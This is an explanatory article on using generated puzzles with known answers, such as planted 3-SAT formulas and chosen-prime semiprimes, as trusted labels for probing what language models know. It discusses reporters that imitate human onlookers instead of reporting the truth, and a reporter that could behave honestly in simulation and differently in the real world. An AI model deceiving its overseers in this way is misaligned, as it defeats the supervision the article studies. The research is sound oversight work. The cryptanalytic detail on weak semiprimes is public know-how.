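# Hard puzzles generated with known answers as trusted labels for AI oversight

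## Why supervisors want questions whose answers they fixed in advance

A *planted instance* is a problem built around a solution chosen in advance, so its maker knows the answer without having to solve it. For example, someone who multiplies the primes 101 and 103 to get 10403 already knows its factors, while anyone given only 10403 has to search for them. With much larger primes, a computer can still do the multiplication in an instant, but finding the factors by any publicly known method can take longer than anyone could wait. Computer scientists use these problems to test solving programs. They are also useful for overseeing AI because they give supervisors reliable answers to questions the supervisors could never have worked out themselves.

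In machine learning, an example's *label* is the answer that goes with it. A *trusted label* is a true-or-false verdict on a statement that the supervisor can rely on without trusting the model. Trusted labels are easy to get for simple questions but scarce for problems too hard for humans to solve, where supervisors need them most.

### What labels written by people teach

Developers steer language models largely with labels and ratings from people, which works as long as people can tell right answers from wrong ones. When they can't, a model trained to imitate people may repeat their mistakes, and a model trained to earn high ratings may produce errors that the raters don't catch, as *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) points out. A bigger model probably won't fix this, because the problem is what the training rewards.

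The model may still encode the right answer. Researchers often call this the model's knowledge. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) uses the word as shorthand for information about the world that the model's weights encode, and that definition is enough here.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses an imaginary vault to show why that information is hard to get out. An AI guards a diamond by predicting what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. A second component, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on scenes simple enough that they can be sure of the answer.

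Two different reporters pass this training. The *direct translator* translates the predictor's model of events into human terms. The *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would conclude, and outputs that. Both give the same answer on every scene that people label correctly, so those labels provide no reason to prefer the direct translator. If a labeller makes a mistake, the labels favour the human simulator, because it reproduces the mistake. The two reporters give different answers when the camera shows a diamond but the diamond is gone, which is the one case the owner really cares about.

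More labels of the same kind don't help, but it would help to have a set of cases where an onlooker has no idea of the answer and someone else knows it.

### Burns's narrowing argument

Burns and colleagues tried to do without labels. They worked with a model's *activations*, the numbers a neural network computes on its way to an output. A *probe* is a small classifier that reads one property from those numbers. Most probes are linear, which means they compute little more than a weighted sum. Researchers choose this form because, as *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) explains, a linear probe can read what the activations encode but is too simple to learn the task itself.

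Contrast-consistent search (CCS) turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, one answering yes and the other no. It then looks for a probe that assigns the statements probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true. The two should add up to one, so the search penalises (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))². A probe could satisfy that by assigning one half every time, so the search also penalises the square of the smaller probability. The search uses no labels showing which statement is true. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the probes reached 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on labels.

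The search doesn't distinguish a perfect probe for truth from a perfect probe for falsehood, because both incur zero penalty, so someone still has to decide which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues sketched a way to settle this from the logic of conjunctions, but in their tests they took whichever reading scored better, so one bit of information still came from labels.

In the same year Collin Burns, the paper's lead author, described how the approach might extend to a model that knows more than any person. His argument relies on *truth-like features*, which are quantities readable from a model's activations that behave consistently like truth values, whether or not they are what the model believes.

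1. A model will consistently represent only a few truth-like features. When it processes a claim, it may be useful to represent whether the claim is true, and whether a person would think so. Representing whether Bill Gates in particular would think so is hardly ever useful, unless a prompt asks for it.
2. A consistency search can list these features. Having found one, the researcher searches again for another that also behaves consistently but doesn't correlate with the first, and carries on until nothing new turns up.
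3. One item on the list is what the model actually believes.
4. Picking that item out takes only as much information as it takes to choose from a short list. Burns guessed at one to three bits, which means two to eight candidates, and thought that even ten bits (1,024 candidates) would not be very different.

If this is right, supervisors would have a much smaller problem. They would only have to choose from a set of existing options, rather than teach a model what truth is through thousands of examples, some of them wrong.

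Burns hoped to supply the last few bits without labels too. On a question that only the model can answer, the feature for human opinion should stay near 50% while the feature for the model's belief strongly favors one answer. This separates those two features but doesn't rule out another candidate that Burns considered, "what a misaligned AI system would say", which can be confident and wrong. For that case, Burns offered a more speculative test, which relies on a simulated liar's activations revealing when it lies.

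Paul Christiano, who had co-written the vault report, replied to Burns that models more likely than not represent truth simply enough for Burns's method to work, at least for some time past human level, though he did not find Burns's argument for this very convincing. He added that using any available labels could only make the method more likely to work, but that a method that needs labels to perform well is probably overfitting. He was unsure whether to search by consistency and validate with labels, or to train on labels and validate by consistency.

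Planted instances suit the first arrangement. A trusted label on a problem that no person can solve does what Burns wanted the fifty-fifty test to do, and it also counts against a candidate that is confidently wrong about that problem. Each label provides at most one bit of information, but Burns estimates that only a few bits are missing.

The weak point is the premise that truth-like features are few. Farquhar and colleagues proved that the consistency test alone doesn't single out truth. For any yes-or-no property of a question, a probe can make both penalties zero by giving the "yes" statement probability one and the "no" statement zero when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't. The proof shows only that such probes could exist, so they also tested what the search finds in practice. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews.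 On Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to chance, and many runs of CCS sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. The methods found the opinion of a character named Alice when the prompt gave it.

Another reader of Burns's argument gave a concrete example of the worry about how many truth-like features there are. Suppose a model stores each of d facts on its own axis, with a plus sign for asserting the fact and a minus sign for denying it. Then each of the 2^d ways of assigning signs to the axes yields a feature that flips correctly under negation, and a handful of bits is far too few to choose among them. This encoding is artificial, and nobody has shown that real models use it or reliably counted such features in real models. Some evidence supports the weaker claim that truth-like features exist. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings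 in Language Models* (2025) proves that a simplified model can learn to separate true from false sequences along a single direction, though the information needed to do so became inaccessible in a more flexible version of the model.

The banana result is less damaging to a scheme with trusted labels than to one without them. A feature that tracks a random word will agree with the labels only about half the time, so a small number of labels is enough to expose it. The Alice result is a better warning for such a scheme, because a feature that tracks somebody's opinion can agree with the truth on a great many questions.

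### Problems that come with their answers

In computer science, an *instance* is one concrete case of a general problem. For example, factoring 10403 is an instance of the factoring problem. A *certificate* is evidence that lets anyone check an answer quickly. The number 101 is a certificate that 10403 is not prime, since one division confirms that 101 is a factor. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has such a certificate. "Quickly" here means that the checking time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the instance.

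The Clay Mathematics Institute's *P vs NP* gives an example in which four hundred students want one hundred places in a dormitory, and the dean has a list of pairs who must not both get in. Checking a proposed list of a hundred names is easy, but finding one by trial looks hopeless because there are more possible lists than atoms in the known universe. The appeal of planted instances depends entirely on this gap between checking and solving. The belief that the gap exists is well tested, but no one has proved that any problem of this kind is as hard as it looks.

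The other standard example is *3-SAT*, a logic problem in which the task is to find true-or-false values for a set of variables that satisfy every clause of a formula. Each clause joins three *literals* (a variable or its negation) with "or". *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (2026), which tests language models on such formulas, describes a simple way to plant a solution by picking a hidden assignment, drawing random clauses, and discarding any that the assignment violates. If the hidden assignment makes A and C true and B and D false, the clause "A or B or not-C" stays because A is true, and "not-A or not-B or D" stays because B is false. The clause "not-A or B or not-C" is discarded because all three of its literals are false. The puzzle's maker therefore knows one assignment that satisfies all the remaining clauses, however many there are.

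A *generator* is a randomised program that makes instances and their labels in this way. *Planted-solution SAT and Ising benchmarks from integer factorization* (2026) combines the two examples by building satisfiability formulas from factoring problems.

A puzzle's maker can be wrong about how hard it is. In 1874 the economist William Stanley Jevons multiplied two primes to get 8616460799 and thought it unlikely that anyone else would ever learn what they were. A modern computer finds the primes, 89681 and 96079, in a few milliseconds, according to Weisstein's *Jevons' Number*. The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) quotes Donald Knuth's remark that Fermat, two centuries before Jevons, could have found them on the back of an envelope in under ten minutes. A puzzle that turns out to be easy still has a correct label, but it no longer tests whether a solver can find answers that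 a person can't.

The closest precedent for planted labels is in the vault report. Christiano and colleagues considered having one trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the onlookers, and then write the labels. The operator knows what happened because they planned it, so their labels expose a reporter that merely simulates an onlooker. Christiano and colleagues then found a different reporter that does match the labels. It draws the best conclusions possible within human concepts, as an onlooker would who systematically checked every trick a human operator might have used. It fails later, when the AI exploits physics that no human understands.

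The same objection applies to planted instances. People understand what a factor is and only lack the time to find a large one, so a feature for "what a person would conclude with unlimited time and patience" would pass every test that a generator could produce. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* raises a related concern about proposals to train reporters in simulations where the truth is known, which is that a reporter may translate directly in simulation and do something else in the real world. The same concern applies to reporters trained on puzzles.

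### Freshness and shortcuts

Two considerations decide how much a planted label is worth, and they pull in opposite directions.

The first reason is that a generator can make a new puzzle after a model's training has ended, so the model cannot have seen it. Other labels for tasks beyond human ability don't have this advantage. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested a label-free method on identifying which of two blog posts a man had written, a task at which pretrained models far outdo people. The correct answers come from a record of who wrote each post, so they don't depend on human judgement of the text. But the collection of posts is fixed, and any fixed collection can end up in training data, a problem known as *contamination*.

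The second is the *shortcut*, a surface statistic that lets a program predict the label without solving the problem. The 3-SAT recipe above throws out only clauses that disagree with the hidden assignment in all three places, so the literals in the remaining clauses agree with it slightly more often than chance. Programs can use this bias. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) describes a solver specialised to random planted formulas, which starts from statistical guesses at the hidden solution and then repairs them. In theory, shortcuts can be much more accurate. *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach* (2020) constructs a problem at least as hard as anything in NP for which a superficial feature classifies the output of every efficient generator almost without error.

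A shortcut would be especially harmful here because a supervisor may mistake it for the model's belief. If a feature inside the model tracks traces that the generator leaves in its puzzles, it will agree with the trusted labels but be useless on questions from any other source. Generating new puzzles does not help, because they carry the same traces.

No published experiment appears to have run the whole scheme on a language model, which would mean generating hard puzzles with known answers, listing the model's truth-like features, and using the known answers to choose among them. The evidence has to come from related work on generators, solvers, benchmarks and probes.

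*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment, which combined label-free search with labels from an easy task, judging which of two numbers is larger. One version took 128 or 256 candidate directions in a model's activations and gave more weight to those that did well on the easy labels, which is similar to choosing from Burns's menu. When the prompt asked for factual correctness, almost every method sorted politicians' statements by political leaning instead. The exceptions were ensembles of the directions along which the activations varied most, but no technique was reliable across all the tests. People can easily tell which of two numbers is larger, so such labels cannot be used to distinguish a feature for truth from a feature for what people would say. It is not known whether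 hard planted labels would do better.

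## When a hard problem can be made together with its answer

Anyone can build a puzzle around its answer, but the puzzle can be hard for everyone else only if *one-way functions* exist. These are functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Modern cryptography relies on them, but nobody has proved that any exist. If none do, then for any generator a supervisor writes, someone else could write a program that solves almost all of its puzzles without taking much longer than the generator took to make them.

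### Why a good generator is a one-way function

A function f is one-way if a fast program can compute f(x) from x but no fast program can work backwards. More exactly, suppose someone picks a random n-bit input x and publishes f(x), and a program looks for any input x′ with f(x′) = f(x). The function is hard to reverse if every fast program's chance of success eventually falls below each inverse power of n (1/n, 1/n², and so on). As before, "fast" means that the running time is bounded by a fixed power of n (polynomial time), and the program may use randomness. Multiplying two large primes is the most familiar candidate.

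A generator uses random bits r to produce an instance and its answer. Let g be the function that takes the same bits and outputs only the instance. Impagliazzo (1995), in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, pointed out that anyone who could invert g could also solve the puzzles:

1. Take a published instance x.
2. Invert g to find random bits r′ that would have produced x.
3. Run the generator on r′ and read off the answer that comes with x.

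The bits r′ may differ from the ones the maker used, but this doesn't matter, because the generator attaches a correct answer to x on every run that produces x. So the puzzles can be hard only if g is one-way. The same argument applies to true-or-false labels.

Pass and Venkitasubramaniam also give the converse in *Is it Easier to Prove Theorems that are Guaranteed to be True?* (2020). Given a one-way function f, the maker picks a random x, publishes y = f(x), and asks for any input that f maps to y, already knowing that x is one.

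That is a search problem, whereas supervisors need statements that are true or false. One-way functions are enough for those too, because cryptographers can use them to build *pseudorandom generators*, programs that stretch a short random seed into a longer string that no fast test can distinguish from a truly random one. Suppose a generator turns n bits into 2n, and the statement is "this string came from the program". If the maker ran the program to get the string, the statement is true. If the maker tossed 2n coins instead, it is false except with probability at most 2^−n, since the program can output at most 2^n of the 2^(2n) possible strings. No fast method can guess these labels much better than chance, because it could then be used to distinguish the program's strings from random ones.

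### Hard in the worst case or hard on average

Planted labels need *average-case* hardness, which means that a typical puzzle from the generator is hard. The best-known conjecture in the field, P ≠ NP, doesn't guarantee this. *P* is the class of yes-or-no problems that a fast program can solve, and a problem is *NP-hard* if fast programs can translate every problem in NP into it. If P ≠ NP, every fast program fails on some instances of any NP-hard problem. This is *worst-case* hardness, and the failures could still be so rare that nobody encounters one.

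Average-case hardness is defined only for a problem paired with a way of generating instances. For example, it is NP-hard to decide whether a graph contains a clique (a set of points all joined to one another) of a given size. But if a generator makes only graphs that can be drawn without crossing lines, a fast program can always find the answer.

Impagliazzo calls a problem "easy on average" if some algorithm, given an instance and a failure rate δ, always either answers correctly or replies "don't know". The algorithm may give up on at most a fraction δ of the instances, and it must run in time polynomial in both the size of the instance and 1/δ. The definition describes a contest between a person who sets problems and a person who solves them. If a problem is easy on average, a setter who samples instances at random needs at least some fixed power of T to find one that takes the solver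 time T, so the solver's time is at most polynomial in the setter's.

Programs now solve many NP problems that come up in practice, but they have not broken cryptography. *rethinking hueristica* (2024), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, explains that both can be true because solving the problems that come up in practice is different from solving NP problems easily on average. The success of commercial satisfiability solvers is therefore weak evidence, in either direction, about whether puzzles designed to be hard are hard to solve.

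### Five possible worlds

Impagliazzo sorted the possibilities into five worlds, using the story of a schoolteacher, Professor Grouse, who wants to humiliate the young Gauss in front of the class. Grouse has to set a problem that Gauss can't solve and then show the class the answer. A supervisor who wants trusted labels also needs hard problems with known answers.

| World | What is true there | Hard instances | Hard instances with known answers |
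|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something close to it | None | None |
| Heuristica | NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average | They exist, but finding them is itself intractable | None that anyone can make efficiently |
| Pessiland | Some NP problems are hard on average, but there are no one-way functions | Easy to make | None that anyone can make efficiently |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key cryptography is impossible | Easy to make | Easy to make |
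| Cryptomania | Strangers can agree on a secret over a public channel | Easy to make | Easy to make |

In Heuristica, Grouse might need a week to find a problem that Gauss couldn't solve in a day, and a year to find one he couldn't solve in a month.

Pessiland is the world that should worry a supervisor, because Grouse can easily set problems there that defeat Gauss but can't solve them either. Hard puzzles would be plentiful, but nobody would have labels for them. Pass and Venkitasubramaniam proved that Pessiland must also contain hard search problems in which every instance is guaranteed to have a solution. That guarantee doesn't provide useful labels, because someone who knows that a solution always exists, but not what it is, can only mark every statement of the form "this has a solution" as true. A probe that always outputs "true" would match those labels perfectly.

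Planted labels therefore need Minicrypt or Cryptomania. Proving P ≠ NP would rule out only Algorithmica. According to the survey *Average-Case Complexity*, whether one-way functions can be derived from P ≠ NP is a long-standing open question. Impagliazzo thought in 1995 that the real world looked most like Cryptomania, but he called the existence of public-key cryptography "fragile at best". His reason was that every system then thought secure was a variant of three designs, all of which could be broken with fast methods for factoring and a related problem, discrete logarithms.

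### The generator's random bits as a certificate

Even if one-way functions exist, a generator is limited in what it can produce. The limit involves *coNP*, the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "no" has a certificate that anyone can check quickly. Whether a 3-SAT formula has a solution is a question in NP, because a satisfying assignment certifies a "yes". Certifying a "no" seems to require an argument that covers every assignment, and nobody knows how to keep all such arguments short. Researchers commonly assume that this is impossible, which amounts to assuming that NP and coNP are different.

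Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster proved in *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach* that if a generator runs in polynomial time and always attaches the correct label, every puzzle it produces has a certificate for its answer, whether that answer is yes or no.

When the program outputs a formula w labelled "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable", the random bits z that it drew are a certificate for that label. The label can be checked by rerunning the program, using z in place of new random bits, and confirming that it outputs w with the same label. The check is quick because the program is quick, and z is short because a quick program cannot draw many bits. Since both labels have such certificates, the task of labelling the generator's instances lies in both NP and coNP, written NP ∩ coNP. Nobody has to publish or keep z, because the definition only requires that a certificate exists.

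This task is therefore not NP-hard, provided NP and coNP differ. If it were, a fast program could translate any formula into one of the generator's instances with the same answer. The random bits used to generate that instance would then certify the answer for the original formula, so every unsatisfiable formula would have a short certificate, which would make NP equal coNP. For a similar reason, no efficient generator can produce every instance of an NP-hard problem with its label.

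The proof assumes that every label is correct, so it doesn't apply to a maker who accepts a tiny error rate. For example, in a random 3-SAT formula with n variables and 10n clauses, each clause rules out one eighth of all assignments, so the expected number of satisfying assignments is 2^n × (7/8)^(10n), or about 0.53^n. With 100 variables, this is roughly 10⁻²⁸. The maker can safely label such a formula "unsatisfiable" without a certificate.

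Yehuda and colleagues build their problem, on which every efficient generator produces trivial data, from a set of strings called L₁. The probability that a given efficient program outputs a member of L₁ shrinks towards zero as the strings get longer. They then put one extra bit in front of every string. The correct answer is "yes" if the bit is 1 and the rest is outside L₁, or if the bit is 0 and the rest is inside it. Solving the problem in general requires recognising L₁. But in nearly all the strings that an efficient generator can produce, the part after the first bit is outside L₁, so the first bit alone almost always determines the answer.

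Yehuda and colleagues present this as an NP-hard problem, but they construct L₁ in their appendix without showing that it is NP-hard. The claim is also doubtful because, if L₁ were NP-hard, anyone could produce a member of L₁ at will by writing a formula with a known solution and translating it, unless the translation shrank formulas drastically. The example still shows how a problem can be hard in general but trivial on every instance a generator makes. They conjecture that many real NP-hard problems have a milder form of the same defect, and a network they trained on generated database queries learned to exploit its generator.

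### Easier than NP-hard can still be hard

The theorem limits how hard generated puzzles can be, but the limit is high enough to include factoring. The yes-or-no version of factoring is "does N have a prime factor smaller than k?" The factor itself certifies a "yes", and the complete list of prime factors certifies a "no", since anyone can multiply them together and quickly check that each one is prime. For example, 10403 = 101 × 103 certifies that 10403 has no prime factor below 100. Factoring is therefore in NP ∩ coNP, and nobody knows a fast way to do it on an ordinary computer.

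Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, either. Impagliazzo wrote that there was no theoretical reason why it should be intractable, and that confidence came from researchers having searched for a good method for more than twenty years without finding one. Algorithms had improved greatly over the same period, so he saw no reason to think they would stop improving. The mathematician Peter Shor had also just shown that a quantum computer could factor quickly.

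The theorem implies that a problem's being NP-hard doesn't show that the puzzles a supervisor's program generates from it are hard. Someone who plants solutions in 3-SAT formulas therefore needs evidence that those formulas are hard. The theorem also implies that generated puzzles never cover the whole problem. This is more serious for people who want to train a network to solve satisfiability in general, which is the use Yehuda and colleagues had in mind, than for a supervisor choosing among truth-like features, who needs only some statements that people can't settle.

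### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Much of the evidence that a problem is hard comes from failed attempts to find a fast method for solving it. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026), written around 2024, gives as its first reason for believing P ≠ NP that many people had worked on such problems without finding one, though it adds that this is not mathematical evidence. It gives the same reason for believing that nobody could substantially speed up the standard algorithms for two other well-known problems.

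In October 2026, AI systems overturned a belief of this kind. The *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, was the conjecture that solving 3-SAT takes exponential time, meaning that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm needs time 2^(cn) on formulas with n variables. A stronger version, SETH, held that as a formula's clauses get longer, no algorithm can remain much faster than trying all 2^n assignments.

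Both are false. On 26 October OpenAI announced an algorithm that decides whether a formula with clauses of any fixed length is satisfiable, and also counts the solutions. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives its running time as (n+m)^O(1) · 2^O(n log log n / √log n), where m is the number of clauses. The proof came with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the hypothesis independently. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Simpler human-written proofs followed within days. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reports that a month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary 18-page proof, for which they had used ChatGPT extensively.

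This matters much less for actual puzzles than for theory. In the new running time, the exponent is n multiplied by a factor of about log log n / √log n. That factor goes to zero, which refutes the hypothesis, but it shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, and ignoring a constant that the notation hides, it is still about 1 when n is a thousand and about two thirds when n is 2^100.

In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026), the computer scientist Stefan Szeider used OpenAI's own parameter choices to work out how large an input must be before the algorithm does anything other than exhaustive search. By Szeider's calculation, the version that achieves the stated running time searches exhaustively on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits. The version in the body of OpenAI's paper does so until a formula has at least 2^(10^10) variables.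 No computer could store a formula large enough for either version to do anything else, so a planted formula with a few hundred or a few million variables is exactly as hard as it was before October.

Computational Complexity points out that the result brings nothing new for problems such as the travelling salesman, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Lower bounds that researchers had derived from ETH, including some on finding cliques in graphs, have lost that support, though they may still be true. ETH was a statement about the worst case and never guaranteed that formulas with a planted solution were hard, so a puzzle maker had no grounds to rely on it for that even before this result.

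### HAWK and the revision of beliefs about hardness

In July 2026, Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, that did change the difficulty of instances people might use. HAWK's designers had entered it in a contest run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for signatures that would withstand quantum computers. A HAWK key pair works like a planted instance. The owner generates a secret key and a public key together, and an attacker who has only the public key has to work backwards to the secret one.

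The scheme relies on the difficulty of a problem about *lattices*, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. An *automorphism* is a transformation, such as a rotation, that maps a lattice onto itself. Earlier work had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a non-trivial automorphism could mount an attack, but left open whether HAWK's lattice had one that could be found efficiently. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years when Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found such an automorphism. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the whole effort, including checking, took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing. The supervisor had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly helped with project management.

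The attack halves HAWK's effective key size. For HAWK-256, the small version, the expected number of steps needed to recover a key dropped from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The attack still takes exponential time, larger keys remain impractical to break, and other lattice schemes are unaffected. Doubling the key size would restore the old level of security but remove much of what made HAWK attractive.

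Sometimes there is no such repair. SIKE, another candidate for quantum-resistant encryption, had passed NIST's early tests, but in 2022 researchers showed they could break it with an hour of computation, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*. Anthropic adds that the attack ran on a laptop.

Both schemes had far more scrutiny than a supervisor's home-made puzzle generator is likely to get. This is a reason to use problems that cryptographers have attacked for decades, and to expect to change the problem sizes as attacks improve. AI attacks could also make the problems that survive them more trustworthy. Matthew Green, a cryptographer quoted in Willison (2026), hopes that in the best case AI attacks will give people real confidence in the problems that cryptography relies on, unless the attacks undermine all of those problems.

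Planted labels stay correct after a new attack is discovered, but the attack may let others find the answers too. If a model has found a method that people don't know, the labels become more useful for choosing among its truth-like features, since the model may now represent the right answer to questions that people can't settle. If a puzzle is too large for anything to solve, the model doesn't know the answer, so a probe can't find it there.

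## Making semiprimes from chosen primes

A *semiprime* is a product of two primes. It is the simplest planted instance to make, because the generator is short and the answer is the two primes. Most mistakes happen while choosing the primes, and the resulting product usually still looks as hard to factor as any other number of its size.

### The procedure

To make a 512-bit semiprime, which has 154 or 155 digits, a generator takes these steps:

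1. Fix the length of the primes, here 256 bits each.
2. Draw 256 bits from a random source designed for cryptography, then set the first two bits and the last bit to 1.
3. Test whether the result is prime. If it isn't, discard it and draw again from scratch.
4. Find a second prime in the same way.
5. Reject the pair if the primes agree in their first hundred bits, or if either has appeared in an earlier puzzle.
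6. Multiply the primes, publish the product N, and store the primes p and q where the model can't read them.

Setting the last bit to 1 makes each number odd. Setting the first two bits to 1 makes each prime at least three quarters of 2^256, so the product is at least 9/16 of 2^512 and always has exactly 512 bits. Without this step, some products are too short. O'Donoghue, Tomašev and colleagues (2026), in *Semiprime Factorization with Discrete Diffusion and Beam Search*, drew primes below 2^34 without fixing the first bit. Of the 100,000 products they set aside to test 68-bit factoring, only 15,523 had 68 bits.

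Their generator also starts from a random number and moves up to the next prime, which makes primes that follow a long gap more likely. For example, fourteen starting points (113 to 126) lead to 127, but only two (101 and 102) lead to 103, so 127 comes up seven times as often. This bias probably doesn't help anyone factor a large product, but drawing new random numbers until one is prime removes it and takes little extra computation.

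Primes are common enough to find quickly. Near a large number x, about one number in ln x is prime. For 256-bit numbers, ln x is about 177, so about 1 in 89 odd numbers is prime. A generator that draws random odd numbers therefore needs about 180 draws on average to find two primes. Dividing each candidate by the odd primes below 100 eliminates about three quarters of the draws before the slower test begins.

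That slower test is usually *Miller–Rabin*, which checks a property that every prime has and most composite numbers lack. To test an odd number n, a program writes n − 1 as 2^s × d with d odd, and picks a random base a between 2 and n − 2. It computes the remainder of a^d on division by n, then squares it up to s − 1 times, taking the remainder each time. If n is prime, either the first remainder is 1 or one of the remainders is n − 1. If neither happens, n is certainly composite. For example, 91 − 1 = 2 × 45, and 2^45 leaves the remainder 57 on division by 91. Since 57 is neither 1 nor 90, 91 is composite. The test doesn't reveal the factors, which are 7 and 13.

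An odd composite number passes a round for at most a quarter of the possible bases, so the chance that it passes k rounds with independently chosen bases is at most 4^−k, or about 10⁻²⁴ for 40 rounds. Composite candidates outnumber primes by 88 to 1, so the chance that a number that has passed all 40 rounds is composite can be higher, but it is still below 10⁻²². If p or q were composite, both would still divide N, but N would have more than two prime factors, and a label such as "N has no prime factor below 2^200" could be wrong.

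### Products that are easier than they look

If the two primes are too close together, a solver can find them quickly with Fermat's factorization method. The solver looks for two squares whose difference is N, because x² − y² = (x − y)(x + y). The search starts with the smallest x whose square is larger than N and increases x until x² − N is a square. For N = 10403, the search starts at x = 102, and 102² − 10403 = 1. Since 1 is a square, the factors are 102 − 1 = 101 and 102 + 1 = 103.

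The number of steps is roughly (p − q)² / (8√N). For two random 256-bit primes, this is typically more than 2^240, but if the primes agree in the first half of their bits, the first try succeeds. Two random primes agree in their first hundred bits only about once in 2^98 pairs. The main risk is that a programmer finds one prime and uses the next prime as the second.

Primes in a simple ratio have the same weakness. In 1895 F. W. Lawrence extended Fermat's method to cases where p/q is close to a known fraction u/v. Multiplying N by 4uv gives a number with two nearly equal factors. For example, 15251 = 151 × 101, and 151/101 is close to 3/2. Multiplying 15251 by 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 gives 366024, which is 605² − 1, or 604 × 606. The greatest common divisor of 604 and 15251 is 151. A good estimate of p/q therefore makes N much easier to factor, and a 2023 study tried to train a network to produce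 one.

A different method works when p − 1 is *smooth*, meaning it has only small prime factors. Another result of Fermat's is that a^(p−1) leaves remainder 1 when divided by p, unless p divides a. The same is true of a^M whenever M is a multiple of p − 1. The solver doesn't know p, but can choose an M that is a multiple of many smooth numbers, then compute the greatest common divisor of a^M − 1 and N. For N = 10403, M can be 10! = 3628800, which is a multiple of 101 − 1 = 2² × 5² but not of 103 − 1 = 2 × 3 × 17. The greatest common divisor of 2^(10!) − 1 and 10403 is 101.

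Most large primes are safe from this method. Stamm-Wilbrandt, in *RSA_numbers*, factored q − 1, where q is one of the primes in a well-known 768-bit semiprime, and got 2² × 359 × a 113-digit prime. For the method to find q, M would have to be a multiple of that 113-digit prime, and there is no way to guess it. By a standard estimate, only about one random 256-bit number in 30 million has no prime factor above 2^32.

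A product is also easier to factor if one of its primes is small. The time taken by the *elliptic-curve method*, a relative of the p − 1 method, depends mainly on the size of the smaller prime. *Integer Factoring Records* lists an 83-digit factor that Ryan Propper found this way in 2013. A 1024-bit semiprime with a 40-digit factor would therefore be a poor puzzle, even though it has more than 300 digits. Making both primes the same length avoids this weakness.

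These accidents are all very unlikely when both primes are random and equally long. Bad randomness has done far more damage in practice. The evidence comes from RSA, an encryption scheme in which each public key contains a semiprime. Anyone who factors that semiprime can work out the private key.

In 2012 Nadia Heninger and colleagues collected public keys from millions of internet servers to look for keys that shared a prime. Euclid's algorithm finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers almost instantly, so anyone who has two such keys can find the shared prime and factor both. For example, 10807 and 10403 differ by 404 = 4 × 101, and both are multiples of 101. The search yielded private keys for 0.5% of the servers using TLS, the protocol behind secure web pages. Many of these were routers and similar devices that had generated their keys soon after being switched on, before they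 had gathered enough randomness. A puzzle generator that restarts from a poor random seed could likewise produce semiprimes that share a prime.

In 2017 Matúš Nemec and colleagues described a flaw, called ROCA, in software by the chip maker Infineon. The software gave every prime the form p = kM + (65537^a mod M), where M is the product of the smallest primes (the first 126 for 2048-bit keys). That left far fewer possible primes than the key length allows. Nemec and colleagues estimated that factoring a 1024-bit key would take at most 97 processor-days, and a 2048-bit key at most 141 processor-years. The flaw affected about 750,000 Estonian identity cards.

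The ROCA flaw can also be detected in the public product. Every power of 65537 leaves a remainder of 1 or 10 when divided by 11, so every prime the software made does too, as does the product of any two of them. Only one in five ordinary semiprimes does. Similar checks with other small primes identify a flawed key almost with certainty, without factoring it. This could be a serious problem for trusted labels. If a supervisor used one program to make the numbers for true statements and another for false statements, the remainder on division by 11 could help predict the label.

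A more recent flaw can be seen by eye. In *Factoring "short-sleeve" RSA keys with polynomials*, Ryan (2026) describes real keys whose primes contain regular blocks of zero bits. Many of these keys came from a programming error in old versions of the file-transfer program CompleteFTP. Ryan and Hanno Böck recovered 603 different RSA private keys.

A decimal example shows why such patterns are dangerous. The product of the primes 20011 and 30011 is 600550121. Splitting it into blocks of four digits from the right gives 6, 0055 and 0121, which are the coefficients of 6x² + 55x + 121 with x = 10,000. School algebra factors this into (2x + 11)(3x + 11), and substituting x = 10,000 gives back the two primes. This works because the zeros in the primes kept the multiplication from carrying digits from one block into the next.

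### How hard each size is

Stamm-Wilbrandt timed two free factoring programs, CADO-NFS and msieve, on a home computer with a six-core AMD Ryzen 5 7600X processor, released in 2022. The table uses the CADO-NFS times except at 59 digits, where msieve was faster. The lower rows are challenge numbers that RSA Security published from 1991 onwards. *New RSA number factored* points out that their names are confusing because some give the length in decimal digits and others in bits. For example, RSA-260 has 260 digits, but RSA-896 has 896 bits, or 270 digits. The computing figures for these rows come from *Is RSA broken?*, a website that tracks factoring records.

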